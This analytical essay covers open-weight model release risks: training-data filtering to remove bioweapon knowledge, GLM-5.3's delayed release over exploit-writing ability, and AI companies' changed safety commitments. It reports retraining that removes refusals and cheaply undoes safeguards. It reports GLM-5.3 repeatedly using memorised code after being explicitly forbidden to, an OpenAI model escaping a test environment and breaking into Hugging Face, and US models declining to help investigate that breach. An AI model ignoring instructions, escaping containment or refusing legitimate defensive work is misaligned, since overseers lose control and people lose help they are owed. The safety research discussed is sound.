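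Defenders of these releases can reply that withholding the models would achieve very little. If an attacker can already download Kimi K2, and it is about as useful for biology as gpt-oss, keeping gpt-oss private doesn't stop the attacker. It also denies hospitals, researchers and small companies a model that nearly matched o3 on a test of health conversations.

This is a strong reply about any single release. Adding up ten releases doesn't refute it, because the developer of the tenth model can't undo the other nine releases.

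But the argument applies to benefits too. If an existing model is just as good for an attacker, it may be nearly as good for a clinic, which would then lose little if the new one were withheld. To claim a large benefit and a tiny added risk, a developer has to explain how the new model helps honest users in ways it doesn't help attackers. For gpt-oss, part of the answer was that it performed well for its size and ran on modest hardware, but those qualities would also help an attacker. Wallace and colleagues mention ease of use among the factors their scores leave out.

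Collective limits would deal with accumulation better than one company's restraint, but they need a shared baseline and somebody to apply them. Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that shared baselines for marginal risk are often hard to establish. Government bodies have recognised restrictions on open release as one of the strongest safeguards, but they have no clear procedure for deciding when to use them.

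The fixed limit and the comparison with other models led to the same conclusion about gpt-oss, but they may soon lead to different ones. By May 2026 OpenAI was treating GPT-5.5 Instant as High in both biology and cybersecurity, the first of its Instant models to get that rating. Open models tend to follow closed ones within months. Once one developer publishes a model that dangerous, a second developer with a similar model could truthfully say that releasing it would add little risk, even though OpenAI's threshold would still rule it out. Wallace and colleagues want developers to consider both kinds of risk, but they don't say which should take priority when they conflict.

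## Deep Ignorance and leaving dangerous knowledge out of an open model

OpenAI tested gpt-oss when the model was nearly finished, but a developer can also try to keep a model from learning about a dangerous subject by removing texts on it from the data before training. This is a commitment about the direction of development, and it suits open-weight models because every downloaded copy lacks the knowledge. Several large companies say they filter their data this way, but O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) noted in *Deep Ignorance* that none of them had said precisely what they removed, how much, or whether it worked.

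EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published *Deep Ignorance* in August 2025. EleutherAI had long argued that releasing models helps safety research, and in this experiment it looked for a safeguard that would still work after a model's release.

### How the filter worked

The researchers wanted to remove knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. As a stand-in for it, they used a collection of 24,453 scientific papers that other researchers had assembled for a public test of such knowledge. The filter had three steps:

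1. A language model read papers from the collection and listed technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing. The researchers dropped terms that occurred mostly in harmless biology papers, which left 6,178.
2. A program searched every training document for those terms. About 92% of the documents passed and went straight into the training data.
3. A classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the ones with two or more terms and scored how likely each was to contain the unwanted knowledge. The researchers removed those above a low threshold.

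Some of the classifier's training examples were papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, articles or exams, because the same knowledge can appear on the web in any of those forms. The whole process used 0.83% of the computing power needed to train one model.

The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from the web, and the last 50 billion included far more scientific papers and reference material. One model was trained on unfiltered data. For the "strong filter" model, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search had flagged (8.42% of pretraining documents, or about 35 million). The "weak filter" model differed only in the last phase, where the team ran the classifier on the flagged documents and restored nearly half of them. The filtered models were trained on some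 of the remaining text twice, so all the models had the same amount of training.

Filtering was cheap, but testing whether it worked was expensive because the researchers had to train a separate model for each version of the data. Their computing contract for all the pretraining runs cost $476,000. A company whose model costs hundreds of millions of dollars is unlikely to train a second model on unfiltered data just to measure its filter, which may be one reason the companies have published so little.

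### What the filtered models knew

The public test is multiple-choice, and a model can do well on it without knowing any biology. Picking the longest answer every time scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. Random guessing scores 25% on both the reduced test and this version.

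| | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents removed in the main phase | 0 | 8.42% | 8.42% |
| Documents removed in the last phase | 0 | 9.36% | 4.96% |
| Hazardous biology, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazardous biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The strongly filtered model did no better than guessing with the options hidden. Both filtered models still beat chance when the options were shown, perhaps because some clues remained in the wording or because the models retained some of the knowledge.

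The general tests covered school and university subjects, common sense and reading. The strong filter's half-point drop is small enough to be noise, and nearly all of the weak filter's gain came from one reading test. O'Brien and colleagues reasonably conclude that they saw no damage to unrelated abilities.

The models were small and were trained on little text by current standards; Apertus was trained on 27 times as much. The team stopped adding training data once the unfiltered model could answer half the questions in the original hazardous-biology test. That test measures factual knowledge, which is only part of what someone would need to make a weapon.

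### Why missing knowledge is harder to restore

A model trained to refuse questions about a virus still has the answers in its weights. Someone who wants them only has to retrain the model to stop refusing, and the retraining examples don't need to contain any of the answers. If the model was never trained on text about the virus, whoever retrains it has to supply enough text for it to learn the facts.

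O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering the training data with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of text on a forbidden subject. When they retrained the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, the circuit breaking was quickly undone, but the filtered models' scores didn't change. The articles were not about hazardous biology, so the circuit-broken model must have had the knowledge all along.

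The researchers then retrained the models on papers about the removed subject. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps (rounds of corrections to the weights). The filtered models resisted this retraining for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the best earlier methods.

That is still a small amount of training, about 1/1,800 of the text the models had already been trained on. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps can almost certainly run thousands. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that someone who already had suitable text could reverse the safeguard with less than $100 of computing.

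O'Brien and colleagues expect obtaining the text to be an attacker's main obstacle. They point out that the public test and its collections of papers cost more than $200,000 to make. Some of that money must have gone on writing exam questions, which an attacker wouldn't need. But the papers were a fairly harmless substitute for truly dangerous material, which should be harder to find and take more expertise to recognise.

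Only one person has to pay to retrain the model if that person then reposts it. Filtering is therefore most useful against people who lack the skill to retrain a model and don't know anyone who has.

The team also tried to strengthen the safeguard by training filtered models on deliberately false biology, but this often raised the models' scores on hazardous biology. The researchers suspect that the models still learned enough of the subject's vocabulary from the false documents to guess better.

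### Information the user supplies

Filtering can't stop a model from using information that somebody gives it later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the abstracts, which is a good reason to combine the two methods. But no combination held up when the researchers both retrained a model and supplied it with information.

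How much this matters depends on the user. An expert who has already found the right paper may need little help from a model. A novice with the same paper may not understand it, but a filtered model that reasons well could still explain it.

### Later experiments

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) have since tested whether filtering could remove medicine while keeping biology. They chose medicine because their models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities. A document filter has to keep or delete a whole document, such as a news report on the war in Syria that might contain only two sentences about a disease. Rathi and Radford instead removed just the medical words and phrases.

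Their largest filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. They did slightly worse than unfiltered models in biology, with no measurable loss in other subjects. When the researchers filtered by word, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they filtered by document, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing power.

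The filter's effect grew with the size of the model, since unfiltered models improve at medicine faster than filtered ones as they grow. Maiwald and colleagues found the same pattern in a different kind of model and cite another team that found it in language models of up to 5 billion parameters. This is encouraging because the most concerning models are far larger. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses, or from a few it finds with a search tool during use.

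The evidence on retraining is less encouraging. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing the document filter took only 1.5 times as much text as undoing a standard method for making a trained model forget, while undoing the word-level filter took 13 times as much. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also removed medicine, from models with up to a billion parameters. Undoing document filtering in the largest took only about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. O'Brien and colleagues used 3,000 times as much text.

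Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers measured recovery. Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as recovered once it predicted the text of medical papers as well as an unfiltered model did. A model can probably pick up the style and vocabulary of medical papers well before it can answer hard questions about them. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that filtered models will generally resist 300 million tokens of further training.

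Glarou and Jaggi also found a way to make filtering harder to undo. Every 50 steps during pretraining, they adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. Undoing the combined safeguard in the largest model took about 2.1 million tokens, 20 times as many as filtering alone. That is a large improvement for a simple change, though an attacker could still process that much text very cheaply.

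Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, studied protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of words. Biologists use these models to predict what a mutation will do, and developers usually publish the weights. The team left viral proteins out of the training data for models of up to 3 billion parameters. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, and 99% as much for other proteins.

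The filter therefore separated the two subjects well on average, but most of the loss came from one virus family, the retroviruses. The researchers found almost no effect for several other families. Retraining on the missing proteins restored the lost performance in even the largest model for less than $80. The researchers conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself, and that developers may also have to control access to the models or the data needed to retrain them.

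### Why OpenAI's filtering had no clear effect

OpenAI had much less success with gpt-oss. It halved several collections of biology text and reused GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. To test whether this had worked, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar general ability whose biology text had not been halved. After they trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well at biology as o4-mini, which they had expected to do better.

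The simplest explanation is that, for much of the biology, OpenAI removed some of the documents but not all of them. If ten documents explain a technique and a developer deletes five, the model can still learn it from the other five. The comparison was also less controlled than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, where the models had the same design and differed only in their data. Other differences between gpt-oss and o4-mini could have hidden an effect of the filtering.

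Casper and colleagues suggest that how well filtering works may depend heavily on how a developer does it. They add that attempts are hard to compare because developers often don't publish how much data they removed or how much computing power the filtering used.

Wallace and colleagues suggest that because halving the biology text made so little difference, an attacker might gain little by training gpt-oss on more of it. But they did not test this, and elsewhere in the paper they say that restoring the filtered documents might make the model more dangerous.

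### Which abilities a filter can separate

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, such as detailed virology. Abusive language is different because a model can produce it without specialist knowledge. Other researchers have found that models trained on less toxic text are sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers, perhaps because a model has to recognise abuse to avoid it.

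Filtering out facts also weakens a model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects. Glarou and Jaggi measured how much less likely a filtered model was to answer questions correctly. In their largest model, ordinary document filtering had about a third as much effect on biology as on medicine, and very little effect on other subjects.

Cybersecurity is harder still, because attackers and defenders need the same skills. A programmer fixing a flaw has to understand how somebody could exploit it, and an attacker can learn from the same articles the programmer reads. Security teams also search for unknown flaws in their own software, using the same methods as an intruder. If a developer removed all text on the subject, its model would be worse at writing secure code, and the software people built with it would be easier to attack.

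A keyword list would also work less well for hacking than for virology. Virology papers contain many terms that hardly anyone else uses, whereas an article about a security flaw consists largely of ordinary programming vocabulary. And much of a model's hacking ability comes from general skills such as writing code, planning and persisting with a long task. The retrained gpt-oss failed at hacking mostly because it lacked general skills like these. A developer can't filter them out without making the model worse at everything else.

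Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem. A developer might still be able to leave out some narrow material, such as working code for particular attacks, but a capable programming model could probably write much of it anyway. For cybersecurity, controlling who gets a model, and when, looks more promising than controlling what it learns.

### Who decides what to leave out

*Deep Ignorance* did not draw a new line between dangerous and useful knowledge. The earlier team that built the public test had chosen the papers, a language model chose most of the keywords, and the researchers set the classifier's threshold. O'Brien and colleagues say they did not try to define acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, which a developer of a real product would have to do. The experiment also did not commit EleutherAI to anything about its future models.

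A random sample of what even the weak filter removed shows how much else can go. It included:

- a review of whether infections play a role in Crohn's disease
- a study of blood cells from patients with hepatitis B
- an encyclopedia entry on combining antibiotics
- a news story about oil prices during the pandemic
- an article on a college basketball tournament that Covid-19 had cut short
- a programmer's question about protecting software from copying

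The last three are plain mistakes, and better filters should make fewer of them. With a stricter threshold, the classifier removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents, about a ninth of what the keyword list removed, though it presumably missed more of the material it was meant to catch. *Bergson* (2026) describes a tool that could help. Its developers retrained the strongly filtered model on the missing subject and traced which words contributed most to what it learned. Removing those words reduced the model's learning 21 times as much as removing words at random.

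More precise filters won't solve the problem with the first three documents, because they are medical texts that somebody might reasonably want a model to know. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure what specialists would lose. They left virology and medical genetics out of their test of harmless biology because those subjects overlapped too much with the hazardous ones. Some of the "hazardous" questions also cover knowledge that is useful in medicine. One is about which modified viruses are good at carrying genes into cells, which gene therapists need to know. Part of the fall in scores on these questions is therefore a loss to medical research.

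The loss may be modest in practice. A filtered model answers questions well about papers it is given, so a hepatitis researcher can supply the relevant ones. The researcher's laboratory could also retrain the model on its own field. But attackers can use any such method just as cheaply and easily, so a filter that does little harm to specialists probably gives little protection against people with the same skills.

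A company with a closed model can avoid much of this conflict by giving some users more access than others. O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting trusted users connect a filtered model to a database of the missing knowledge. Rathi and Radford suggest offering the public a filtered model and vetted users a complete one. An open-weight developer could publish the filtered version and keep the complete one behind its own service. But it would then have to decide which virologists to trust, and researchers who need to run a model on their own machines would have only the filtered version.

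Outsiders can test a published model for gaps in its knowledge, but they can't tell from a gap whether the developer removed the subject on purpose or which documents it deleted. A developer that filters for safety could make its choices easier to check, as the Apertus team did, by publishing its criteria, the share of documents it removed from each field, and a way for specialists to report mistakes. It would need to do this before training, because correcting a mistake afterwards means training the model on the missing material.

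## GLM-5.3 and a two-week delay for safety at a Chinese open-weight lab

Developers can't easily filter hacking skills out of a model without making it a worse programmer, but they can decide who gets the model and when. In August 2026, the Beijing company Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to work on safety, because the model was unusually good at finding security flaws and turning them into attacks. OpenAI had done the same with GPT-2 in 2019, with a longer delay.

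### Two weeks in August

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Nathan Lambert noted in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* that subscribers to Z.ai's coding service could use the model immediately. Selected security partners got access in controlled settings. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company wanted to test and strengthen its controls before publishing the weights. It published them on Hugging Face on 28 August. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai did not release them under the permissive MIT licence it had used for the previous model, GLM-5.2.

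Gabriel Wagner, a governance researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that this was, as far as he knew, the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying a release of weights. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) quotes the remark. Wagner is well placed to know, but he isn't a detached observer, because Concordia AI wrote a risk framework for open-weight models with Z.ai.

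The delay probably cost Z.ai very little, because customers could pay to use GLM-5.3 throughout, and for two weeks no other company could host it more cheaply. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article written while Z.ai was still withholding the main model's weights, reports that the company had already published the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash. The article gives no cybersecurity scores for Flash, so it is hard to tell whether releasing it made the delay less effective.

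### Whether Z.ai trained the model to hack

Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws, but wrote in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, that this ability "developed faster than we expected". The company had the model practise cybersecurity tasks in simulated environments and rewarded it for finding flaws. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, which came out only two months earlier, and all its gains came from post-training.

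The largest gains were in writing exploits, programs that use a flaw in software to make it do something its owner never allowed. In its own tests, Z.ai compared the two GLM models with closed models from Anthropic (Fable 5) and OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Sol).

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known flaws in source code | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
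| ExploitBench: building exploits for known flaws | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym: exploit tasks solved within six hours, out of 869 | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 was slightly better than the closed models at finding flaws but well behind at exploiting them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says that Z.ai set out to build a model that was better at programming and could also find flaws, and that the model learned to exploit them as a side effect because doing so earned rewards. Z.ai could have foreseen some of this, because people often prove that a flaw is real by making the program fail. CyberGym requires models to do the same, so a model that practises finding flaws has already taken the first step towards exploiting them.

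A promise about pre-training alone would not have covered these gains. To catch and respond to them, a developer also has to test for dangerous skills during post-training and decide beforehand what it will do if a score rises faster than planned.

### What Z.ai checked and what it published

Z.ai said its security partners would evaluate GLM-5.3 before the general release. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists the layers of protection the company described: systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks.

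Only the refusal training is built into the weights, and Z.ai admitted on X that it couldn't control what people did with a published model. Much of the work it described would therefore have made the hosted version safer, although Z.ai had delayed the downloadable one.

The model card describes in detail how Z.ai ran its capability tests, including the time limits. It doesn't name the partners, report what they found, give a refusal rate or describe any change Z.ai made between 14 and 28 August. OpenAI published far more about its worst-case tests of gpt-oss. Z.ai also announced the length of the delay at the start, so readers can't tell whether a bad result would have extended it.

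The company had already made a more demanding promise in May 2024, when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul under its Chinese name, Zhipu AI. The signatories agreed to define thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds. GLM-5.3's model card gives no threshold for hacking, so outsiders can't use the Seoul promise to judge whether Z.ai should have published the weights.

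Z.ai could not easily have defended the release by comparing the model with other open ones, as OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab did with theirs. GLM-5.3 scored 54% on ExploitBench, against about 32% for Kimi K3, the leading open-weight model of July. The comparison was more favourable for finding flaws, since DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 83.3% on CyberGym in Z.ai's table. A developer that measured only the ability to find flaws would have concluded that GLM-5.3 added almost nothing, and would have missed how much it added in exploiting them.

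### What outside testers found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, published the first major outside assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, almost three weeks after Z.ai released the weights. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far and put it around four months behind leading US systems.

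CAISI completed its assessment of the previous model, GLM-5.2, on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release, and published the main findings nine days later (CAISI, 2026). At that pace, a two-week delay would have been too short to assess GLM-5.3, even if CAISI had received it on the first day.

Anthropic published its own assessment on 29 September. GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected defenders in April. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) also found the safeguards weak. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, so it benefits when customers think a free rival is dangerous. But its finding about capability is close to CAISI's, since GLM-5.3 came out four to five months after Mythos Preview.

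Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, ran 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. Each required the model to plan a route through a network, complete steps that depended on earlier ones, and recover from failures. A model that can build one exploit may still be unable to carry out a whole attack, which also takes planning and persistence. GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. It refused none of the 13. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though the scenarios were not identical.

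Irregular also asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that the researchers had planted in open-source software. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs the researchers examined. A model that remembers the original program can spot the change, which is much easier than finding an unknown flaw. Irregular had seen closed models use remembered code too, so the problem affects many tests of flaw-finding. GLM-5.3 also repeatedly output remembered code when the researchers had explicitly forbidden it, which should worry any company that gives such a model access to its own systems.

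Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment on Irregular's report. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Reuters that China's AI industry needed more safety testing, and expected its leading labs to make corrections.

### A test that nearly missed the danger

Japan's AI Safety Institute nearly published a falsely reassuring result. It used ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks based on known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model submits its exploit to a grading program, which runs the exploit and awards up to 16 points based on how much control it gains.

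In the first round, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points and GLM-5.2 averaged 2.80. The institute found from the logs that GLM-5.3 had never called the grading program in 32 of the 41 tasks. The researchers then changed three settings in their own software that controlled whether the model received its earlier reasoning back and whether its reasoning mode was on. GLM-5.3's average rose to 8.34, while GLM-5.2's rose only to 3.37. Claude Opus 4.8, included for comparison, scored 5.22. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports these results, which the institute published on 30 October.

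The corrected score is close to Z.ai's own, which works out to about 8.7 points. CAISI's score was higher, about 9.8, but CAISI gave the model three attempts at each task and counted the best one. Three testers, one of them the developer, therefore roughly agree on how well the model does on this benchmark. If, during the two-week delay, one of Z.ai's security partners had made the same mistake as the Japanese institute, it could have reported that GLM-5.3 was less dangerous than its predecessor.

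GLM-5.3 reached the highest level of control in eight tasks, Opus 4.8 in one and GLM-5.2 in none. 日本時事新聞 also lists the institute's reasons for caution. V8 was running on its own, without a browser's other protections, so success didn't amount to breaking into a computer. The flaws were already public, and the model may have read about them in training. But the institute warned against taking comfort from low scores, because anyone with the weights can try different tools and settings.

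The evidence had also been changing faster than the testers could publish it. In August, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggested that alarm about open models might be exaggerated, citing a July evaluation in which Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice in a V8 task. In the Japanese test, GLM-5.3 did so in seven. The Japanese institute had reported on 2 October that advanced exploit skills had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent, but it had tested GLM-5.2, and GLM-5.3 had already been available to download for five weeks.

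### How far open models trail closed ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones in cybersecurity. It matched each open model with a closed one that performed about as well, then counted the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months for recent models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

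The shorter figure comes from 70 separate tasks, such as finding a weakness in a website or breaking a code. The researchers gave each model five attempts per task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it.

The longer figure comes from simulated networks, one of which requires 32 steps that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released a little under seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer of these networks. A model may also have stalled because it lost track of a long plan, even if it could have carried out the next step. The simulated networks have no defenders trying to stop the attack.

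AISI did not try every way of getting the best performance from the open models, so it probably overestimated the gap slightly. It also warned that its results could not be used to predict whether open models would match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Later figures for GLM-5.3 suggest that it largely matched that jump within five months.

Like Lambert, AISI sees the gap as time to prepare, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws. A two-week delay lengthens a four-month gap (about 17 weeks) by about an eighth, and a seven-month gap by about a fifteenth. The extra time has some value, but only if people use it to prepare.

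Repairing flaws is probably the most useful thing defenders could do during the delay. Z.ai launched a public ledger of 2,436 flaws its models had found in 269 open-source projects. Axios reports that more than 1,000 were of critical or high severity. Maintainers starting on those on 14 August would have had to repair more than 70 a day to finish before the weights came out, and users would then have had to install the repairs. Anthropic gave trusted defenders several months with Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 flaws, but finding a flaw is usually quicker than getting everybody to fix it.

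Z.ai could have waited longer, though only until someone else published a similar model. Several Chinese companies were releasing strong open-weight models within weeks of each other, so that might have taken only months. In that time, defenders would have known roughly what was coming. A longer delay would also have given CAISI and others time to test the model while their findings could still affect the decision to release it.

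Z.ai can't reverse that decision now. The Hugging Face page for GLM-5.3 has recorded about 410,000 downloads in a month and lists 37 compressed versions. The model is still hard to run because it needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, according to KIberblick. That excludes most hobbyists, but a criminal group could rent the hardware or steal access to it. Japan's institute cites a reported case in which attackers ran an open-weight model on a hijacked cloud account.

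### What defenders gain from open models

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a tool for defence, writing that an open world "must also have an open shield". The company offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. Guillermo Rauch, head of the web-hosting company Vercel, expected the model's low price to be "a boon for defensive security work", according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026).

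Price matters because defenders have to check all of their software repeatedly. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI estimated an average cost of $6.12 with GLM-5.2 and $15.17 with Claude Opus 4.6. A volunteer project might be able to afford regular scans at the lower price. Attackers pay the lower price too, and the Japanese institute estimated that running GLM-5.3 on all 41 browser tasks cost about $679.

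The best evidence for the defenders' case involves GLM-5.2, an earlier model that Z.ai released without such a delay. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the breach after leading US models declined to help because of their safety rules.

An investigator has to read the attacker's code and work out what it did, which can trigger a safety filter because it resembles planning an attack. CAISI's July assessment had reported, as a finding about safeguards, that GLM-5.2 would help develop exploits, and the same permissiveness may have made the model more useful to Hugging Face. A closed company could have given Hugging Face's investigators a less restricted model, so the case doesn't prove that they needed downloadable weights. But that requires someone at the company to approve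 the request while the breach is still going on.

Fasano and colleagues also accept that defenders can benefit from GLM-5.3, but nobody has measured whether defenders benefit more than attackers do. Defenders can scan their own source code before releasing it, which most attackers can't do with commercial software. But an attacker needs only one flaw the defender has missed, or one hospital that hasn't installed an update.

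### The dispute over open weights in 2026

GLM-5.3 came out during a public argument about whether companies should publish models this strong. The technology industry's open letter in July, which Microsoft published, had defended open weights. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, backed the letter, and Nvidia also set up an alliance to promote open AI for cybersecurity. Three days after Z.ai's announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to it in a post warning that such models would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He urged organisations to scan their systems with AI before attackers did.

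Nvidia and OpenAI both have a commercial interest in what they recommend, since Nvidia sells chips to the people who run open models and OpenAI sells access to closed ones. That makes evidence from elsewhere useful, and the government tests support part of each position. Open models are approaching closed ones in hacking ability, as Brockman warned, and they are cheap enough for defenders to use widely, as supporters of open weights argue.

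Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who also wants the leading companies to slow down, has said that Anthropic never sought a ban on open weights. That leaves open what Anthropic would have wanted Z.ai to do. Stronger safeguards would have discouraged casual misuse, especially through services that host the model, but skilled attackers could have removed them. A critic who opposes a ban but wants to stop those attackers therefore has to ask for other measures, such as longer delays, agreed thresholds or restrictions on who gets the strongest models.

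Many supporters of open weights worry about limits on access because these restrictions give a few companies power over everybody else's security. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using their models most capable of writing exploits. A large American bank will probably qualify, but a volunteer in a country on bad terms with Washington may not, even if millions of people depend on the software they maintain. The companies can also change their rules or prices, and a customer with no alternative has to accept the changes.

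Hugging Face's experience lends some support to this concern, since an American company had to turn to a Chinese model after an attack by another American company's system. But publishing the weights to solve this problem has a serious drawback, because it gives the same model to every attacker who can run it. Governments could instead require companies to offer defenders access on fair terms, with a quick appeal for anyone the companies refuse. That would shift some power from companies to governments, which won't reassure people in countries those governments distrust.

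The US government has been developing its own framework for models with strong hacking skills, and in August Axios reported that the Trump administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open-weight ones. An American rule could stop American companies from hosting GLM-5.3 or building products on it, but it would not stop a company in Beijing from publishing the next version. It would have the least effect on attackers, who can run their own copies.

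## Promises on pace and openness that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta changed

Z.ai kept to the two-week delay it announced. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta took positions that were meant to last for years and could have required them to give up far more. Anthropic promised to stop training stronger models if its safeguards fell behind, then withdrew the promise in February 2026. Meta argued that open models were safer, then kept its newest leading model closed. OpenAI's website still includes a 2018 promise to give way to a careful rival, but the company's newer principles omit it.

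### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI first published its Charter in April 2018, according to Willison. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI feared that the last stage of building AGI would become a race that left no time for safety. It therefore promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

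Under this promise, OpenAI would give way only to a careful project that was already ahead. The promise therefore avoids the usual objection to slowing down alone, which is that a careful developer lets a careless one take the lead.

But OpenAI also decides whether a rival shares its values, takes safety seriously and is close enough to succeed. Someone who puts the rival's chances at 55% would tell OpenAI to stop, while someone who puts them at 45% would not, even though the two barely disagree about the evidence. The Charter also commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, on the grounds that advocacy alone wouldn't give it enough influence. OpenAI has spent billions of dollars to stay there, so its investors and staff have strong reasons to conclude that no rival qualifies.

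The Charter made only a forecast about openness. OpenAI expected to publish less for safety and security reasons, as it did with GPT-2 ten months later, and expected sharing safety and policy research to become more important.

### Where the Charter stands now

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the promise to assist a rival and a cap on investors' returns as parts of a structure meant to give the company the right incentives. OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025, when it restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. But the promise gained some legal backing. Delaware's attorney general agreed not to object to the restructuring on several conditions, including that the new company use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission (Delaware News, 2025). OpenAI also signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum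 of Understanding* (2025).

Six months later, OpenAI's chief executive published a new set of principles that left out the promise, as Euronews (2026) pointed out. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". Unlike the Charter's promise, this could apply even when OpenAI is ahead. But Altman doesn't say what would trigger such a period, or commit OpenAI to giving way to anyone. He also says OpenAI will update its positions as it learns and be open about changes to its principles.

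The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) reported in September that the Charter was still online and that OpenAI had said little about how it regarded the promise. The promise matters now because Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If AGI is that close, a rival with similar models would easily meet the two-year test, and the dispute would be about whether the rival was ahead and careful enough.

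The attorneys general could try to hold OpenAI to the Charter, but a court would find it hard to rule on which AI company has the right values. They secured a more practical check in the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's non-profit parent. The committee can halt a model's release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested two delays and that its questions had caused others. He gave few details, so outsiders can't judge how serious the problems were. The members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff.

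### A pause after an accident

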